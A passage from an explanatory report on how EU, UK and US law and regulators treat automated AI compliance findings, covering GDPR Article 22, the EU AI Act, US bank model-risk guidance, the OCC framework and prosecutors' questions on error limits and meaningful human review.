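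In other cases, the savings didn't last. Australia had to return about A$750 million it had collected through Robodebt, and it also paid compensation. Michigan refunded people it had wrongly accused and paid the settlement as well. TD Bank kept its compliance budget flat for years, and the penalties probably cost it more than adequate monitoring would have.

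## What law and regulators require

None of the rules described here sets a permitted error rate. US authorities punished TD Bank for leaving transactions unmonitored, not for exceeding such a rate. The rules differ mainly in which findings an organisation may accept automatically. EU data protection law restricts automated decisions that seriously affect a person, UK law now allows most such decisions if the person can object, and American bank regulators largely leave the choice to the bank.

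Data protection law mainly protects people from false alarms, while anti-money-laundering law mainly punishes banks for missed violations. An organisation can therefore comply with one and still break the other.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody complains.

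The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22 doesn't apply to most compliance findings. A defective clause in a supplier's contract normally concerns a company, and the GDPR protects only people (including sole traders). A finding that the organisation has met its password rule doesn't significantly affect anyone. Closing an alert about a customer's payment usually doesn't either, because nothing changes for the customer. Bank B's automatic closure of low-scoring alerts would therefore raise few problems under Article 22, even if some of those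 payments were criminal.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a token gesture, such as merely signing off on a decision, does not count as human involvement in decisions that Article 22 covers. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

An organisation that ranks severity by its own losses can't rely on those ranks to find these decisions. It is safer to mark every type of finding that could seriously affect a person, separately from its severity rank.

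### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A dispute over a refused loan reached the EU's Court of Justice, where SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

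The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the bank often couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Suppose a vendor's model scores customers for signs of fraud, and a bank's analysts close nearly every account that scores above 90. Under the Court's reasoning, the score may count as the decision, even though an analyst signs each closure. The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, but a bank that scores its own customers could face a similar argument.

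The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers rely too much on the AI, since careful reviewers also agree with an accurate AI. The organisation would have a better defence if it could show that its reviewers catch planted errors and that they looked at evidence the score didn't include.

A second ruling, in February 2025, affects what the organisation has to record. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. An organisation that logs only a verdict and a confidence score would struggle to give such an explanation.

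### A closed account and a suspended payment

Closing a customer's account has a legal effect because it ends a contract. The 2018 guidelines list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect, along with denying child benefit. An organisation therefore needs one of the three exceptions to close accounts on an AI finding alone.

The contract exception is hard to use because the authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly. If a person could reasonably make the decision, automation may be merely convenient rather than necessary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing the exception even when a person could have made the decision.

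The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, sets a more specific rule for banks. It lets them use AI in customer checks but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship. The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where a report of suspicious activity is involved. A bank in the EU should therefore plan to have a person confirm every refusal or closure, whatever the AI's error rate.

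It is less clear whether suspending a payment affects someone significantly. Holding a card payment for an hour probably doesn't, but freezing someone's wages for three weeks probably does. An automatic finding can therefore be lawful at first and become unlawful within days if nobody reviews it. One solution is an automatic hold that ends after a day unless a reviewer confirms it. The bank can still block suspected fraud quickly, and it has a reason to assign enough staff to the review queue.

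### Which compliance tools are high-risk under the AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates tools rather than individual decisions. Its strictest ordinary duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used for purposes the Act lists.

| Use of the tool | Likely status |
| --- | --- |
| Checking supplier contracts or password controls | Not on the list |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the entry on credit scoring |
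| Assessing people's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Deciding for a public authority whether to grant or withdraw essential benefits | High-risk |
| Monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour | High-risk |

Software that reads traders' messages for signs of misconduct also monitors workers, so the last row could apply to it, which may surprise compliance teams. A listed tool can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task such as sorting files. This exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their behaviour or reliability.

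The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The GDPR applies in the meantime, so the delay doesn't permit an employer or benefits agency to automate a significant decision.

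### Residual risk and oversight

Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an error limit. The provider, usually the company that develops the tool, has to reduce the tool's risks until the residual risk (what remains after precautions) is "judged to be acceptable". It must also test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or the acceptable level of risk.

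This means the provider and the organisation that uses the tool, which the Act calls the deployer, may accept different error rates. A provider might consider a 5% error rate acceptable for the average customer, while one bank's limit for the same findings is 1%. The provider has to declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions, but the bank still has to work out whether that is good enough for its own cases.

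Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. That is a weak requirement, because even trained physicians reasoned less accurately when they received flawed AI advice.

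Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk to people's health, safety or rights.

These rules generally don't require a person to confirm every output. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a deployer could accept some findings from a high-risk tool automatically if Article 22 of the GDPR allows it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for some police and border work. Few compliance teams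 use such systems, but this is a rare case of a legislature requiring a second reviewer.

### The United Kingdom's change of default

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. The UK now generally allows significant automated decisions with safeguards, while the EU bans them with three exceptions. Under the UK rules, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade union membership.

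UK data protection law would therefore allow a bank to close an account on an AI finding alone if the bank used no sensitive data and provided the required safeguards. Other duties, such as those on equality or the fair treatment of customers, may still prevent the closure.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation has to consider how far profiling led to the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. An employee who suspends a payment because of a data match, and looks at nothing else, seems to add little to the decision.

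The main weakness of these safeguards is that they can come after the decision. A family that loses a benefit can object the next day and still go without the money for weeks, much as families did in HMRC's Child Benefit scheme.

The right to human intervention also requires people to be available to review decisions. If a bank automatically closes 1,000 accounts a month and a fifth of the customers object, it needs enough staff for 200 reviews a month. A low number of objections doesn't prove that the decisions were right, because some customers won't understand the notice or know how to reply.

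The Information Commissioner's Office has warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*. This responsibility matters more as organisations replace models that only produce findings with agents that also act on them, for example by freezing an account.

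### American bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. For banks, the closest thing to a rulebook was the 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. They also withdrew a 2021 statement about models that support compliance with money-laundering rules, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

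The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* leaves error limits to each bank. A bank compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and may need to adjust or rebuild the model if errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds. It should examine models more rigorously if they influence large decisions or serve an important purpose. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier, so a compliance model would usually need closer attention than one that predicts demand for a new product.

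The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", in which the model is criticised by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed. A bank that urgently needs an unvalidated model can limit its use or monitor it more closely. These are sensible principles for a tiered system, but the guidance is not enforceable. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

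It also excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. Suppose a bank handles alerts in three steps. A statistical model scores each alert, a fixed rule closes those below the threshold, and an LLM reads the remaining files and writes a verdict. Only the first step is clearly covered. The rule doesn't meet the definition of a model because it isn't based on statistical theory, and the LLM is excluded as generative AI. The bank would have to develop its own standard for the whole system.

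This freedom has limits. Under the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), supervisors won't criticize a bank for non-compliance with the guidance "alone". But a footnote in the main text lets the agencies still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. A bank that missed thousands of suspicious payments couldn't defend itself by saying that the guidance didn't cover its LLM.

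In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still planned on 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a column in American Banker, supports dropping rules designed for older statistical models but criticises the agencies for not replacing them. It mainly warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI. This appears to be right, since Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination and press banks about uses such as lending and sanctions screening. The examiners were mostly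 gathering facts and had not required particular practices.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (November 2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called AI, so the framework also covers ordinary LLMs and agents.

The OCC (2026) suggests basing a system's risk class on the possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI, because AI mostly adds to risks they already manage, such as compliance and credit risk.

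Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human "in the loop" approves an output before the bank uses it. A human "on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. How much human involvement a bank needs can depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy, whether the bank can reverse the action, and the number of cases.

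Automatic acceptance by definition has no human in the loop to approve each finding. A human could still be on the loop, monitoring the system, but checking a monthly sample would hardly be enough, because the reviewer usually learns of an error long after the bank has acted. Someone would have to watch for signs such as a sudden rise in frozen accounts and be able to stop the system the same day.

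According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Critical findings that are ranked too low fit that description well. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and much of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

The federal agencies seem content with a light approach. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants less regulation of low-risk uses, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). State officials' approaches vary more. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. A group of attorneys general has urged Congress to regulate more strictly, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the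 financial system* (Pape, 2026).

### What prosecutors ask

When US Department of Justice prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, they consider how good its compliance programme was. Their guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, has included questions about AI since September 2024.

Prosecutors ask whether the company manages AI risks as part of its general risk management, and whether it has controls to keep the AI reliable and within its intended purpose. They also ask what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess the AI, and how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. Finally, they ask how the company measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its data analytics.

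Recall matters most for automatic acceptance, and a company can state it only if it has sampled the findings it accepted without review.

The guidance doesn't require a human reviewer for any type of finding, and a good answer doesn't guarantee leniency. But the guidance gives companies a reason to write down, before anything goes wrong, why they chose an error limit. A limit backed by test results and approved by a board in advance is much more convincing than an explanation lawyers put together during an investigation.

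### Who sets the error limit

| Regime | Findings that need a person | Who sets the error limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless an exception applies | The organisation; the law looks mainly at process |
| EU AI Act | No general rule for individual findings, but people must oversee high-risk tools | The provider, before testing |
| UK law | Some significant decisions that use sensitive data, and others if the person asks | The organisation; the law looks mainly at process |
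| US bank guidance | None specified | The bank |
| Justice Department guidance | None specified | The company, though prosecutors may examine it later |

Regulators have good reasons not to set a numerical limit on errors. No single limit suits both paperwork and sanctions checks, and a company could meet one by including thousands of easy findings in the count. But without a set limit, an organisation can choose a lenient one, and the people its mistakes affect may never find out what it was.

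A better rule might require organisations to measure and disclose their error rates without setting a maximum. A benefits agency, for example, could publish the share of suspended payments it later restored. Publishing would be harder for banks, which can't reveal too much about how they detect money laundering, but they could report the figures privately to their regulator.

### Does mandatory review protect anyone?

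Supporters of mandatory review point out that a reviewer may know facts the AI never sees, such as what a customer said by phone to explain an odd payment. Mandatory review also limits how fast an organisation can do harm, because ten people who spend 20 minutes on each case can't close 5,000 accounts in a day.

Critics such as Ben Green argue that human reviewers often miss AI errors, and that their sign-off then protects the organisation rather than the person affected. The American Banker column makes a similar point about company committees. Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but the columnist thinks both existed to confirm decisions rather than challenge them.

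The law partly reflects this criticism. The EU guidelines rule out token gestures, the test in SCHUFA is how much influence a score actually has, and the UK test is whether human involvement is "meaningful". But these tests all concern the reviewer's role. A competent employee with full authority, all the evidence and 20 minutes per case would probably pass them even while missing half of the AI's mistakes. Courts and regulators rarely have the figures to detect this, because few organisations measure what share of AI errors their reviewers catch.

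The American alternative lets companies choose their methods and punishes them for bad results. This can work for missed violations, since prosecutors have the power and the motive to investigate them. It works less well for false alarms, because a customer who loses an account may not know that an AI was involved, and the loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Without a right to human review, that customer may have no practical way to correct the mistake.

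Mandatory review is therefore most useful for findings that take away someone's money, job or access to a service, and much less useful for routine findings about documents and controls. Even for the more serious findings, organisations should measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the person affected should have a chance to reply before the decision takes effect. HMRC's staff were responsible for every Child Benefit suspension, yet most of the families turned out to be eligible. HMRC later introduced a month's notice, so parents can correct a mistake before they lose any money, even if the reviewing official missed it.
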